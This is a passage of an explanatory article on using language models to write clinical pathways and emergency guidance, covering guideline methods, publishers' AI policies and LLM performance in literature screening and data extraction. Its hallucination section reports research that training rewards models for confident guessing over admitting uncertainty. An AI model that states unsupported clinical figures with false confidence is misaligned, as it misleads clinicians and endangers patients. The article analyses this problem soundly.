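# Generative AI in Clinical Pathways and Guidance for Emergency Clinicians, and the Case for Human Judgement

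## What a clinical pathway is and how a model can write one

A clinical pathway is a stepwise plan, often a flowchart, for managing one complaint or condition in a given setting. *What is a clinical pathway?* (Lawal, Rotter and colleagues, 2016) traces the practice to the United States in the 1980s and reports its spread to Canada, Australia, Europe and Asia. Until recently, people wrote every pathway. A language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and produces new text in reply to a prompt, can now produce a chest-pain flowchart in seconds. How much this changes depends on the work people did to create a pathway, a good part of which was not writing.

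### What emergency clinicians read

The most thorough text is the clinical practice guideline, a set of recommendations that a professional or public body issues after reviewing the evidence. Acute coronary syndromes (ACS), for example, are heart attacks and unstable angina, in which the heart muscle suddenly gets too little blood. The Heart Foundation's *Australian clinical guideline for diagnosing and managing acute coronary syndromes 2025* (2025) describes the heart tracings that suggest a blocked artery, how symptoms vary between patients, and other emergencies that can feel the same. A guideline like this is meant for study, so a doctor with a patient waiting is more likely to open the department's own pathway or a reference article, which reviews one condition for quick consultation. EB Medicine, a publisher for emergency clinicians, has banned machine-written guidance.

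Earlier researchers had counted 37 definitions of a clinical pathway. Lawal and colleagues needed one strict enough to sort studies for a systematic review, and they settled on four criteria. A pathway is a structured plan of care for several professions; it translates guidelines or evidence into local structures; it sets out steps, with time frames or criteria for moving on; and it aims to standardise care for a specific group of patients. The translation into local structures distinguishes a pathway from a short guideline.

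Alerts are messages that the electronic record displays unprompted when a patient's data meet some rule or score. In *The Potential and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in the Emergency Department* (Glauser, 2025), Alister Martin, an emergency physician at Massachusetts General Hospital, likens closing them to a sword fight. The article also describes an algorithm for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that sometimes flagged patients only after a doctor had ordered the antibiotics.

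All of these are clinical decision support, meaning tools or texts that give clinicians patient-related knowledge when they make a decision. The same AI software may or may not count as decision support, depending on how it is used. In *The EM Physician's AI Stack*, Shuhan He (2026) bases the distinction on whether the software influences care. He considers a model that summarises a policy memo an office tool, but once a model affects triage, diagnosis, testing, treatment or follow-up, he wants the evidence that emergency physicians would expect of any clinical test.

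### A chest-pain pathway on two pages

Queensland Health's *Suspected ACS Clinical Pathway* (2026) is a form for patients who may be having a heart attack. It relies on an electrocardiogram (ECG), which traces the heart's electrical activity, and a blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle.

| Part | What the Queensland form contains |
| --- | --- |
| Entry criteria | Chest pain or other symptoms that suggest ACS. A senior doctor reviews the ECG and vital signs within 10 minutes of arrival. Staff do not use the form once they have diagnosed another cause. |
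| Branch points | ECG signs of a blocked artery: start the separate pathway for reopening it. Other high-risk ECG signs or an unstable patient: call cardiology. Neither: go to troponin testing on page 2. |
| Thresholds | First troponin above 39 ng/L in a woman or 54 ng/L in a man: high risk. First troponin below 5 ng/L, at least two hours after symptoms began: low risk. Otherwise: second sample at 2–3 hours. |
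| Doses | Aspirin 300 mg; oxygen if saturation is below 90%. |
| Disposition (where the patient goes next) | Low risk: home, with follow-up by a general practitioner. Intermediate risk: home, with a referral for heart testing within 30 days. High risk: early referral to a cardiologist, with continuous monitoring. |

For example, a woman whose pain began three hours ago has a normal ECG and a first troponin of 12 ng/L. That is too high for the low-risk group but well under the limit of 39 ng/L, so she waits for a second sample. If the second result is 14, the change is 2 ng/L, which puts her at intermediate risk, and she goes home with a referral. If it is 15, the change is 3 ng/L and the form classes her as high risk. A drafting error in the 3 ng/L cutoff would send patients to the wrong place without making the page look any less tidy.

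The numbers also apply only to one laboratory test. Queensland has a separate form for the bedside analyser, and *Type 1 and type 2 NSTEMI in atrial fibrillation* describes the European one-hour rule for a different assay, in which a change of 5 ng/L indicates high risk. The form gives no reasons for its figures, but it states that "clinical judgement relevant to the individual patient always prevails" and that staff must document any departure from the pathway.

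### How people get from a question to a pathway

The reasons lie in how the guideline was made. The Heart Foundation's *Supplementary material A* records that process for the Australian guideline. In 2019–20 the foundation ranked its guidelines by need and put its 2016 ACS guideline first. In mid-2022 expert groups fixed the scope and wrote 13 questions, each specifying a patient group, an intervention, a comparison, an outcome, a time and a setting. The first question is whether adding a risk score to troponin testing helps emergency patients. A note under it defines a major cardiac event as a heart attack or cardiac death, and excludes later procedures to open an artery. The panel had thus decided which outcomes count before anyone searched a database.

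The foundation hired an outside team from the Royal Australasian College of Surgeons to search the literature. The team looked for studies published between January 2015 and December 2022 and delivered evidence summaries in early 2023. Appraisal then followed GRADE, the standard method for rating certainty of evidence and strength of recommendations. Certainty can be high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start near the top and observational studies near the bottom. Raters take off one level for a serious problem with bias, inconsistency between studies, indirectness or imprecision, and two levels for a very serious one. They make a similar deduction where negative results probably went unpublished. They can also add levels, for instance when an effect is large or grows with the dose.

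Strength is a separate rating, either strong or weak. The panel bases it on the balance of benefits and harms, the certainty of the evidence, how much patients' preferences vary, and the cost of the intervention. If the evidence is too indirect for GRADE, the panel can issue a consensus recommendation, which needs a majority of the experts. The Heart Foundation's *About the Guideline* (2025) calls a third class of guidance practice points. These cover the who, how and when of carrying out a recommendation, including drug doses.

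The guideline's recommendation sheet for chest pain, *ACS Guideline Recommendations Risk assessment and clinical decision pathways for suspected ACS*, has four entries. One is a strong recommendation, based on evidence of very low certainty, that patients whose symptoms and ECG point to a blocked artery have it reopened urgently, without further steps in a pathway. The other three, including the advice to use a troponin-based pathway at all, are consensus recommendations. The core of the two-page form therefore rests mostly on a panel's interpretation of the evidence, and a reader could not have worked out the recommendations from the certainty ratings alone. GRADE, as the foundation applies it, allows a panel to make a strong recommendation on weak evidence when enough is at stake for patients.

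The expert groups drafted the text during 2023. An independent reviewer checked the evidence and rationale for each recommendation in early 2024, the public had 30 days to comment that autumn, and professional bodies then decided whether to endorse the guideline. It came out in 2025 and replaced the 2016 guideline (Brieger, Cullen and colleagues, 2026, *Australian Clinical Guideline for Diagnosing and Managing Acute Coronary Syndromes 2025*). The formal search had closed at least two years before publication, although the panel could add later studies relevant to a recommendation.

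Once a pathway is written, a hospital still has to adopt it. *Implementation of the European Society of Cardiology Zero/Two-Hour High-Sensitivity Troponin Pathway* describes how Blackpool Victoria Hospital in England adopted one through teaching sessions for doctors and nurses, posters of the algorithm in busy areas, and work with the laboratory so that everyone read the troponin thresholds the same way.

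Some of this work is mechanical. Two careful people should get the same result when they run the searches, remove duplicates, copy figures out of papers and lay out the flowchart. Appraisal is only partly mechanical, because GRADE supplies the headings but a person has to decide whether a flaw is serious or very serious. Other decisions depend on values as well as evidence, such as which questions to ask, how strong to make a recommendation, and how small the risk of a missed heart attack must be before someone is sent home. A more cautious cut-off misses fewer heart attacks but keeps more healthy people in hospital for hours, and no trial can settle how many of those longer stays are justified to avoid one missed heart attack.

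Panels do reach different recommendations. The American College of Cardiology's *2022 ACC Expert Consensus on Acute Chest Pain* estimates that rapid troponin protocols clear about two thirds of chest-pain patients and put a quarter at intermediate risk. It recommends further observation, and often more testing, for that quarter. Under the Queensland form, intermediate-risk patients go home and have the test within 30 days. The two groups may not match exactly, so the comparison is rough, but the difference seems to reflect the availability of beds and scanners and tolerance for risk more than evidence.

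The people who do this weighing are not neutral either. A co-chair of the Australian panel declared speaker fees from three diagnostics companies. The foundation responded to such conflicts by having members declare them openly and limiting a member's part in decisions where a conflict was significant. The case for human judgement therefore applies to judgement made under rules like these, and it is weaker for a hospital committee that copies a flowchart from a neighbouring hospital.

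### How a language model produces a pathway

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which a program adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its training text well. Further training then shapes the output into useful replies.

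A generative model asked for a chest-pain pathway will list entry criteria, then the ECG, then troponin, because documents of this kind follow that order. It generates the troponin threshold by the same mechanism as the surrounding words. Unless someone has built extra steps around the model, no one has searched the literature, rated the studies or weighed the harms. The text resembles the product of those steps because the training data contained many such products. The draft may well be serviceable for a common complaint, but good prose is not evidence that the work behind a guideline was done.

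Retrieval-augmented generation supplies one of the missing steps by searching a collection of documents, such as published papers or a hospital's own policies, and placing the relevant passages in the prompt. The model then writes its answer from those passages, usually with references. This brings in material newer than the training data and lets the reader check the answer against its sources. The answer can still be wrong if the search returns a superseded guideline or a passage about a different assay, or if the model misstates a correct passage. In *Using generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Scott, Reddy and colleagues (2025) judged that retrieval could screen and summarise literature very quickly, but that models remained limited at assessing the risk of bias in trials. Their literature search ended in August 2024, so their judgement applies to systems that are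 now well out of date.

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no support in its sources. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Vempala (2025), a co-author, separates two stages of training in a talk with the same title. Initial training leaves a model prone to error wherever it cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones. The cut-off for a particular troponin test is probably one such case, because no one could infer it from the surrounding text. Later training makes the problem worse by penalising "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer.

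Suppose a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, so training for a higher score encourages guessing. Vempala proposes to keep 0 for uncertainty and deduct points for errors. If an error loses *k* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right raises the expected score only when *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) is above zero, which means *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reported significantly fewer hallucinations from GPT-5, its model that year, but still described the problem as hard to solve fully.

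### Drafting before publication and answering on demand

How a hallucination affects patients depends on whether the model is used for drafting before publication or for answering on demand. When a model drafts guidance before publication, people can review the draft before any clinician sees it. When a model answers on demand, it writes a new answer each time a clinician asks a question, and no editor checks that answer before the clinician reads it.

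The author, a pharmacist, laboratory staff and an outside reviewer can take days or weeks to check a draft pathway against its source. If they all miss a wrong threshold, it applies to every patient on the pathway until someone notices. But because the text doesn't change between uses, one correction fixes the error for everyone.

When a clinician asks a model for an answer on demand, only that clinician can catch an error, though the harm may be limited to one patient. Scott and colleagues warn that a model can give different responses to the same question, so nobody can vet the answer in advance, and a colleague who asks tomorrow may get a different one. The advantage is that clinicians can ask questions for which no department keeps a flowchart. Hashim Kareemi, an emergency physician in Vancouver, told Glauser about a patient who developed tissue swelling while taking a particular medication.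 Kareemi consulted OpenEvidence, which answers from peer-reviewed sources, about alternative drugs, their doses and the risk of the swelling returning. He insists that doctors click through to the links. Shuhan He is stricter about general-purpose tools. He accepts physicians using a model to compare two public guidelines, but tells them not to use a public model as a consultant for a real patient.

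Clicking through takes time, and emergency departments have little of it. Martin says he has about three minutes with the chart of a patient arriving by ambulance before he has to start making decisions. Kerstin de Wit, an emergency physician in Ontario, told Glauser that patient numbers are at a record, that doctors often see people in corridors, and that they cannot always examine them fully. Interruptions are constant. Doctors also have limited information. According to the Heart Foundation, 50–60% of patients with suspected ACS turn out to have nothing wrong with the heart, and fewer than 5% have the type of heart attack that shows plainly on the ECG. A firm diagnosis may not be possible at first, so the first task is to estimate risk.

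These conditions are likely to encourage automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion in place of one's own checking and judgement. It can lead a clinician to act on a wrong suggestion, or to overlook a problem because no alert appeared. Experiments are needed to establish how strongly it affects doctors who use language models, but these doctors clearly have more checking to do. A doctor who follows the Queensland form relies on checks that other people have already made, while one who asks a model has to check the answer within the same three minutes.

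## Publishers' rules on who may write clinical guidance

A publisher can spare clinicians some of that checking by controlling who writes and reviews a text. EB Medicine keeps language models out of its clinical writing. The publisher of UpToDate, a widely used reference, has people write the articles and lets a model compose answers from them. OpenEvidence has a model compose answers from the medical literature. Most guideline bodies accept some use of AI, but few state which sentences a model may write.

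### What EB Medicine changed in 2026

EB Medicine sells journals and courses that emergency and urgent care clinicians use for continuing education. In August 2023, EB Medicine (2023) announced that all its authors had certified that they wrote their manuscripts without generative AI, and that people had designed the pathways and images. It added a logo reading "AI-FREE CONTENT". Its chief executive, Stephanie Williford, said at the time that the company might use AI to raise productivity in other ways. In March 2026, EB Medicine (2026) specified those uses.

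| Kind of work | August 2023 | March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manuscripts | Authors certify that they used no generative AI | No generative or AI-assisted tools |
| Clinical pathways and images | People design them | No generative or AI-assisted tools |
| Recommendations and interpretations of evidence | No separate rule | No generative or AI-assisted tools |
| Research, organisation and production | Unspecified productivity uses | Limited, controlled use |
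| Assessment materials | No separate rule, but the logo signified that clinicians had created all content | AI may draft them from rubrics and templates; experts approve them |

The real concession, in the last row, is that a model may now draft the questions that test what a reader has learned, with a clinician approving them. The headline promise changed accordingly, from "100% Human Authorship and Review" to "100% Expert Clinical Oversight". For clinical content, the ban widened to cover AI-assisted tools as well as generative ones, and any influence on clinical conclusions.

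The policy is unclear about images and research support. In its March announcement, EB Medicine bars any use of AI in images, while Ashoo (2026), who edits the company's interactive pathways, bars only diagnostic images and lists graphics among the permitted uses. Research support is the harder case, because an author who finds studies with an AI tool will draw conclusions from whatever the tool returned. If it missed the only trial with contrary results, it influenced the recommendation, even though a person wrote every word. EB Medicine can keep its promise only if authors also check what the tool left out.

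### The reasons for human authorship

EB Medicine's reasons concern context, clinical experience, responsibility and readers' trust, and they do not all support the same rule.

The argument from context, made in 2023, was that guidance must reflect how people behave and what institutions can do, and that only humans can supply this knowledge. For example, a department with no radiographer at night cannot follow a pathway that calls for an overnight scan. But an author writing for a national journal does not know each reader's hospital either, and someone who does could put the facts in a prompt. The argument is therefore stronger for staff adapting general guidance to their own institution than for someone writing a journal article.

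The company's position on clinical experience has hardened. Andy Jagoda, editor-in-chief of its main journal, said in 2023 that machine intelligence was in its infancy and, for "the foreseeable future", no match for clinical gestalt, the overall impression an experienced clinician forms of a patient. In 2026 he said that clinical judgement "cannot be automated", which makes no allowance for better models. Neither announcement cites a comparison of human and machine drafts. Ashoo makes a more specific claim, which blinded reviewers could check. He thinks a model is poor at choosing the key diagnoses, high-risk features and common pitfalls that good teaching material picks out.

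EB Medicine also says that responsibility for accuracy rests exclusively with its authors and editors. That requires a competent person to approve the text, but not to draft it. EB Medicine's own editors now take responsibility for assessment materials they did not draft. The responsibility rule supports a ban on machine-written pathways only if reviewers miss errors they would have avoided by writing the text themselves. This is plausible, since an author has to look up each dose and a reviewer may only skim it, but it needs evidence.

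Readers' trust is a separate reason to require human authors. If subscribers pay for human authorship, the publisher owes it to them, whatever the error rates turn out to be. Human authorship is also a selling point for a subscription business that competes with free AI tools.

### The order of steps as clinical content

In Handtevy's *The Case Against an AI Chatbot in EMS* (emergency medical services), Peter Antevy, a paediatric emergency physician and the company's founder, argues that the order of steps in a protocol is part of its clinical content. EB Medicine does not make this argument. Antevy writes protocols so that assessment comes before treatment, other measures before drugs, and contraindications before indications. Doses come last, after the reader has worked through the decision that justifies them.

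If a paramedic types "pain dose for a five-year-old" into a chatbot, Antevy expects the model to return the matching line without the earlier steps, any of which might have shown that the child did not need the drug. His clearest example is ketamine, which appears in a typical ambulance service's protocols for pain, agitation and induction of anaesthesia, and sometimes for narrowed airways, at different doses and by different routes. A chatbot asked for "the ketamine dose" must either pick one or list them all and leave a busy paramedic to choose. Similarly, a doctor who asks only for the high-risk troponin threshold from the Queensland chest-pain form could get the correct number without a reminder that the ECG comes first.

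Part of Antevy's case does not apply to emergency departments. A paramedic's protocol defines what that paramedic may legally do, and in 21 American states the state medical director signs it. Physicians, as he acknowledges, work under a broader licence and treat reference texts as references. His point about order does apply, but it is a stronger objection to short answers on demand than to machine drafting. A physician can see the order of a drafted pathway and correct it before release. A developer could also program a chatbot to ask about contraindications before it states any dose, but it is unclear whether this would work at the bedside.

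Antevy accepts software that retrieves the approved page and shows it unchanged. His company sells decision support to nearly 3,000 ambulance and hospital customers, and the article ends with an invitation to book a demonstration.

### UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence

Wolters Kluwer, the publisher of UpToDate, still has people write the source text but uses a model to compose answers from it. The company's *UpToDate Clinical Intelligence Model* reports 7,600 contributing experts and 10,000 topics. When a study appears that could change care, authors and specialty editors revise the topic, peer reviewers read it, and another editor reviews the grade of the recommendation. UpToDate Expert AI draws solely on this material. By the company's account, the software breaks a question into its elements, identifies the content it needs, assesses the relevance of each piece, and composes a response.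 More than 250 pieces of clinical logic and instructions guide the process, and the company validates responses against tens of thousands of criteria written by its editors.

Those criteria test the system as a whole, so the human review UpToDate is known for covers the source text but not each generated answer. A model can still misstate a correct passage, even when the tool is closed off from the wider web. Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market* reports the company's claim that this restriction eliminates the chance of hallucination, which is too strong. Peter Bonis, the company's chief medical officer, told the same outlet that hallucinations persist even in systems based on medical content. The tool does show its assumptions, source passage and reasoning at a click, which makes errors easier to find for anyone who looks.

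A closed library also leaves more questions unanswered. Kristen Eckler, who directs UpToDate's clinical content, argues in Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical intelligence for the AI era requires both expert and machine* (2026) that a tool must recognise such questions and decline to answer them.

OpenEvidence is free for health professionals, and the company says that every answer is "sourced, cited, and grounded in the peer-reviewed medical literature". A preprint review, *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, describes the method as retrieval-augmented generation on curated sources. Those sources include a good deal of expert synthesis. OpenEvidence says its answers draw on invited reviews and selected figures and tables from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, under an agreement with the journal.

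The two products therefore differ more in when the evidence is weighed than in which sources they use. An UpToDate author reconciles conflicting trials before anyone asks a question. OpenEvidence's model does much of this when it receives the question, and librarians at Quinnipiac University warn that no expert or peer reviews the result.

OpenEvidence has tried to answer part of this criticism with EvidenceGrade, a feature launched in July 2026 that adapts the GRADE method to show how certain the cited literature is. The company says that standard models tend to give a small observational study the same weight as a blinded randomised trial (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). Even an accurate certainty rating would cover only half of what GRADE does, because GRADE also rates the strength of recommendations.

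Both companies gain if doctors accept their account of what matters. Wolters Kluwer owns a library that took 30 years to build, so it has an interest in arguing that the library makes answers safe. It also reported that other AI tools gave dangerous advice in its internal tests, such as stopping an antidepressant abruptly, but Fierce Healthcare's article about the tests does not name the tools. OpenEvidence, which had raised more than $300 million when that article was published, needs doctors to rely on generated answers. Bonis also said that tools that sell advertising to drug companies might be biased, but did not name any.

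### What guideline bodies permit

The Guidelines International Network (GIN), which connects more than 100 organisations that write guidelines, has published conditions for using AI but has not banned it. In *Principles for Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Health Guideline Enterprise*, Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2025) list eight principles and leave the details to each guideline group: transparency, preplanning, additionality, credibility, ethics, accountability, compliance and evaluation. The paper's introduction, reposted on an Italian site as *Attenzione all'intelligenza artificiale in medicina* (2025), includes rating the certainty of evidence among the tasks that AI might support. EB Medicine would count that as interpreting evidence and forbid it. GIN also plans to extend its checklist for guideline developers to cover AI, according to its page *About the Artificial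 Intelligence Working Group*.

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has the most ambitious plans. Its *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation* sets a goal of halving the staff time behind each piece of guidance by 2030, starting with guidance on health technology. NICE still needs copyright approval before it can plan tests of AI tools for literature reviews. Sonabend-Friend (2026), in *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE*, describes how the institute tests a possible use of AI. Staff optimise a model on one part of the data, test it on independent data, compare it with human performance on measures they chose beforehand, and record the time saved. Sonabend-Friend also lists future possibilities, including simulating a committee and having software complete an entire systematic review without human intervention. Citeline's *AI Could Be Used ‘In The Deliberation’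 Of HTA Reviews In England* reports that NICE sees a role for AI in decisions about medicines. (HTA is health technology assessment, which judges whether a treatment is worth its cost.) These ideas are not current practice, but they would involve AI in the weighing of values, which EB Medicine reserves for people.

NICE is more cautious about evidence that others send it. *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* tells manufacturers and outside assessors to justify any AI method, and to present more explainable methods first where these might be robust enough.

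The World Health Organization (WHO, 2026) gives its staff a list of allowed and forbidden uses of AI. Staff may use it to review literature and draft web articles from verified WHO data, and the list refers them to WHO guidance on cross-checking the output. They may not use it to automate tasks that require human judgement. The example given is performance reviews, so it is unclear whether drafting a recommendation would count. WHO's list of additional chapters for its guideline handbook includes one on strong recommendations from low-quality evidence, but none on AI.

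The *Statement of Principles* (2026), which the American College of Emergency Physicians shares with other emergency medicine organisations, keeps authority over patient care with physicians and requires disclosure when AI supports scholarly work. None of its ten principles covers whether a model may draft a clinical policy. The American Academy of Emergency Medicine (AAEM) permits AI-assisted writing if the author discloses it, checks it and remains responsible for it, and the policy ends with a note that generative AI helped to write it. AAEM prohibits using generative AI to create intellectual property that needs legal protection.

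Australian guideline developers hold similar views to EB Medicine on human judgement but are more open to AI tools. NHMRC's *AI in Guidelines* summarises a 2026 workshop of about 70 developers, researchers and partner organisations. Participants favoured AI for structured work such as removing duplicates and screening studies, opposed using it to replace expert judgement, and wanted people to treat every output as a draft.

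Even if a publisher bans AI from writing its guidance, clinicians may still read AI answers based on that guidance. In December 2025, ACEP (2025) announced that its clinical policies would be added to OpenEvidence, where a model can draw on them for its answers. GINA's *The Global Initiative for Asthma and OpenEvidence Partner to Deliver Asthma Strategy* describes a similar arrangement for asthma guidance. GINA's income comes entirely from selling and licensing its publications, so it has a financial interest in how AI companies use them.

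### The case against a ban

Opponents of a ban can fairly ask what clinicians can read in the meantime. The formal search behind the Australian chest-pain guideline was at least two years old when the guideline was published, and many questions have no guideline at all. Pennic quotes Samuel Finlayson of OpenEvidence as saying that expert appraisal teams do invaluable work but cannot cover every question that comes up in practice. He has a product to sell, but his point is hard to dispute. Doctors without a guideline rely on memory, a colleague or an old article, and nobody checks those for false information.

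Human authors also disagree, and some have conflicts of interest. American and Queensland advice on chest pain differs, for example. Panels can overlook things too. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Development of Health Guideline Questions* describes an allergy guideline whose panel used language models to suggest questions. The panel finally prioritised 39 questions, including six that its members had not initially thought of. This is a single case, and a new question is not necessarily a better one, but the panel judged these six worth asking.

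On this view, a ban prevents harm from errors in machine-written pathways, such as a wrong dose, but prolongs the harm to patients who get outdated treatment because a new pathway isn't ready. The second harm is harder to see because no one can trace it to a particular sentence.

The argument is strong against a ban on every use of AI, but EB Medicine does not now have such a ban. Much of the delay in producing guidance comes from searching, screening and formatting, which a publisher can speed up with AI while people continue to write the recommendations. The US ear, nose and throat specialists' foundation already uses OpenEvidence to monitor new literature for guideline updates, according to OpenEvidence (2026). The variability of human panels is a weaker reason to let a model write recommendations, because a model's answers vary too. The best reason is that some clinical questions have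 no guideline, but those questions may also have little evidence, and a fluent answer can conceal that.

### Claims that evidence could settle

Evidence cannot decide who ought to bear responsibility, but much of the rest of the dispute is open to measurement:

- Clinicians write safer pathways than a model does from the same evidence. EB Medicine's ban assumes this. Reviewers who do not know the author could count dangerous errors and omissions in both.
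- Expert review catches the errors in a machine draft. EB Medicine relies on this for its assessment materials, and the Australian developers for much more. Researchers could plant known errors and see how many survive.
- Restricting a model to vetted text reduces harmful answers, as Wolters Kluwer maintains. A fair trial would put the same questions to both kinds of product, use independent graders, and count the times a tool answered when it should have declined.
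- EvidenceGrade agrees with trained GRADE raters. Two human raters will sometimes disagree, so their agreement with each other is the benchmark.
- Clinicians who get a direct answer skip more safety checks than those who work through the approved page. Simulated emergencies could test Antevy's argument in this form.
- AI can halve the staff time behind a piece of guidance without making the guidance worse. NICE will have figures for the time. It will also need a measure of quality that it fixed before the change.

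## Turning research evidence into recommendations with a language model

NICE can halve the staff time needed to produce its guidance only if software does much of the work between a clinical question and a recommendation. Researchers have tested models on most stages of that work, usually one stage at a time. In *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 47 such studies and found no validated pipeline that ran from search to evaluation in a working guideline programme. They also warn against ranking the published scores, because the studies used different measures and test sets.

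The first question in the Australian chest-pain guideline, for example, is whether adding a risk score to troponin testing helps emergency patients. A pipeline would process this question in seven stages.

| Stage | Input | Output | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framing the question | A clinical problem: which patients with chest pain can go home? | A patient group, intervention, comparison and outcome | The question omits an outcome that matters to patients |
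| Searching | The framed question | Thousands of titles and abstracts | The search terms miss a relevant study |
| Screening | Titles, abstracts and inclusion criteria | The studies worth using | The model discards a relevant study |
| Extracting data | The full papers | A table of patients, tests and results | A figure comes from the wrong group or time point |
| Judging bias | Each study's methods | A rating of how far flaws could distort the result | The model credits a safeguard that the paper never describes |
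| Rating certainty | All the results for one outcome | A GRADE rating from very low to high | The model overlooks a conflict between studies |
| Wording the recommendation | Certainty ratings, benefits, harms, preferences and costs | Advice for or against, strong or weak | The advice is firmer than the evidence allows |

### Questions and searches

Framing the question seems to be the stage with the least evidence. Altammami and colleagues sort their studies into retrieval, extraction, encoding (putting a guideline into a form that software can process) and evaluation, with no category for framing. The allergy panel took up six questions its members had not initially thought of, which suggests that a model can add to the list of possible questions. Choosing among them is harder to evaluate. For example, if the Australian panel had counted later procedures to open an artery as major cardiac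 events, the same trials could have given a different result.

Searches are easier to measure, using recall and precision. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of relevant studies that a search finds, and precision is the share of its results that are relevant. One older tool in the review by Altammami and colleagues had a precision of 88% but a recall of only 40%, so it is useful for filtering but unsafe for a systematic review. Another method, which adds related terms to a query, reached a recall of 80%. Language models can write database search commands, but the review concludes that they cannot yet run a search or screen the results reliably on their own.

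In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high to update the 2021 version of a German guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, an uncommon blood cancer, and let them search the web freely. About a fifth of each model's cited sources were news reports. Of the 26 new publications that the human committee added in its own update, Gemini cited one and o4-mini-high cited three. Both models date from 2025, so current ones may well search better. Missing a study is still the worst kind of early error, because no later stage will restore it.

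### Screening, and what a guideline costs

The American Gastroenterological Association has tested language models on the next stage, screening studies. In *Large Language Model-Supported Systematic Reviews to Augment Clinical Guideline Development*, Chung, Saberzadeh-Ardestani and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each read every title and abstract, as two human reviewers would, under human oversight. They developed the method on the association's 2021 guideline for Crohn's disease and then tried it on the 2025 update. According to MDedge's *Large Language Models Cut Time, Cost of Guideline Development*, the models took 48 minutes, compared with almost 13 hours for two experienced people, and kept 418 of 4,377 abstracts, including all 25 relevant randomised trials.

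The models also found all 58 relevant trials in four further searches. Missing none of 83 trials in total is a good result, although the true miss rate could still be up to about 3.5%. This high recall came with low precision. Only 6% of the abstracts the models kept for the Crohn's update were relevant trials, so people still had to sort through the rest.

Screening abstracts accounts for a small part of the cost of a guideline. The investigators wrote that a guideline typically needs 5 to 15 systematic reviews, which makes the process long ("more than 60 weeks") and expensive ("more than $140,000"). They did not make clear whether those averages apply to a whole guideline or to one review. They estimated that screening abstracts costs about $2,500 per review by hand and $100 with the models. If the $140,000 covers a whole guideline, the models would save $12,000 to $36,000 over 5 to 15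 reviews, or 9% to 26%. If it covers one review, they would save less than 2%. Saving twelve hours on each of 15 reviews would free one person for about four and a half working weeks, which is worthwhile, but faster screening alone would not halve the cost of a guideline.

The pilot was also limited to randomised trials, which are usually labelled as such in the abstract. Chung and colleagues want more testing on observational studies before anyone assumes the same performance. This matters in emergency care, where much of the research on diagnostic tests is observational.

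In other studies, results have depended on the model and the topic. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tested six models on 23 Cochrane reviews. Across the full search results, the best combinations of model and prompt found between 76% and 100% of the relevant studies, and at most one in ten of the abstracts they kept was relevant. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found at least 90% of eligible studies in every review at the abstract stage, while Qwen 2.5 found 77% to 89%. A guideline group therefore needs to test its chosen model on its own subject. Even so, these models are better than the earlier machine-learning screeners described in *Performance of a Large Language Model in Screening Citations*, whose sensitivity ranged from 24% to 80%.

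Human reviewers also miss relevant studies. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compares a system called otto-SR with graduate-level researchers on 32,357 citations from five reviews. Otto-SR found 96.7% of the relevant studies and the researchers found 81.7%, while both correctly rejected about 98% of the irrelevant ones. The risk that machine screening will miss a trial therefore has to be weighed against the human miss rate, which was nearly one in five in this comparison.

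### Extracting the data

In the same evaluation, otto-SR extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, against 79.7% for the researchers. Its developers then used it to redo and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which took two days according to the conference version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. Otto-SR found 114 eligible studies where the original reviews had 64, though some of the extra studies may have been published after the original searches. After two people verified the output, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. These claims come from the system's own developers, and outsiders cannot easily repeat the work because the tool was still unreleased in 2026, according to the UBC Wiki.

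Other accuracy figures for extraction range from about 75% to 99%, and the choice of studies probably explains much of the spread. Knauer and colleagues gave models the names of 80 landmark cancer studies and asked for ten facts about each. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, with web access, scored 99.2%. Landmark studies are the ones other articles summarise most often, so this was a favourable test. *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* reports 75.3% accuracy for o3 on five newer trials of behavioural therapy for insomnia. Accuracy was lower for numbers than for text such as drug names and study designs. This is a problem for a chest-pain pathway, where a 1 ng/L difference in troponin can change where a patient goes.

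Human extraction is an unreliable standard for comparison. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) describes a review of COVID-19 models in which pairs of trained reviewers agreed on 74% of what they extracted and took about a year to work through 536 papers. Papers on disease modelling are probably harder to tabulate than clinical trials, but the disagreement shows that an answer can differ from the human one without being wrong.

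The research itself has weaknesses. Most evaluations of data extraction have used a single model, a small dataset or a single run, according to *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, and several let a model grade its own output. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026) finds that published studies of language models in systematic reviews rarely include verifiable safeguards.

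### Bias and certainty

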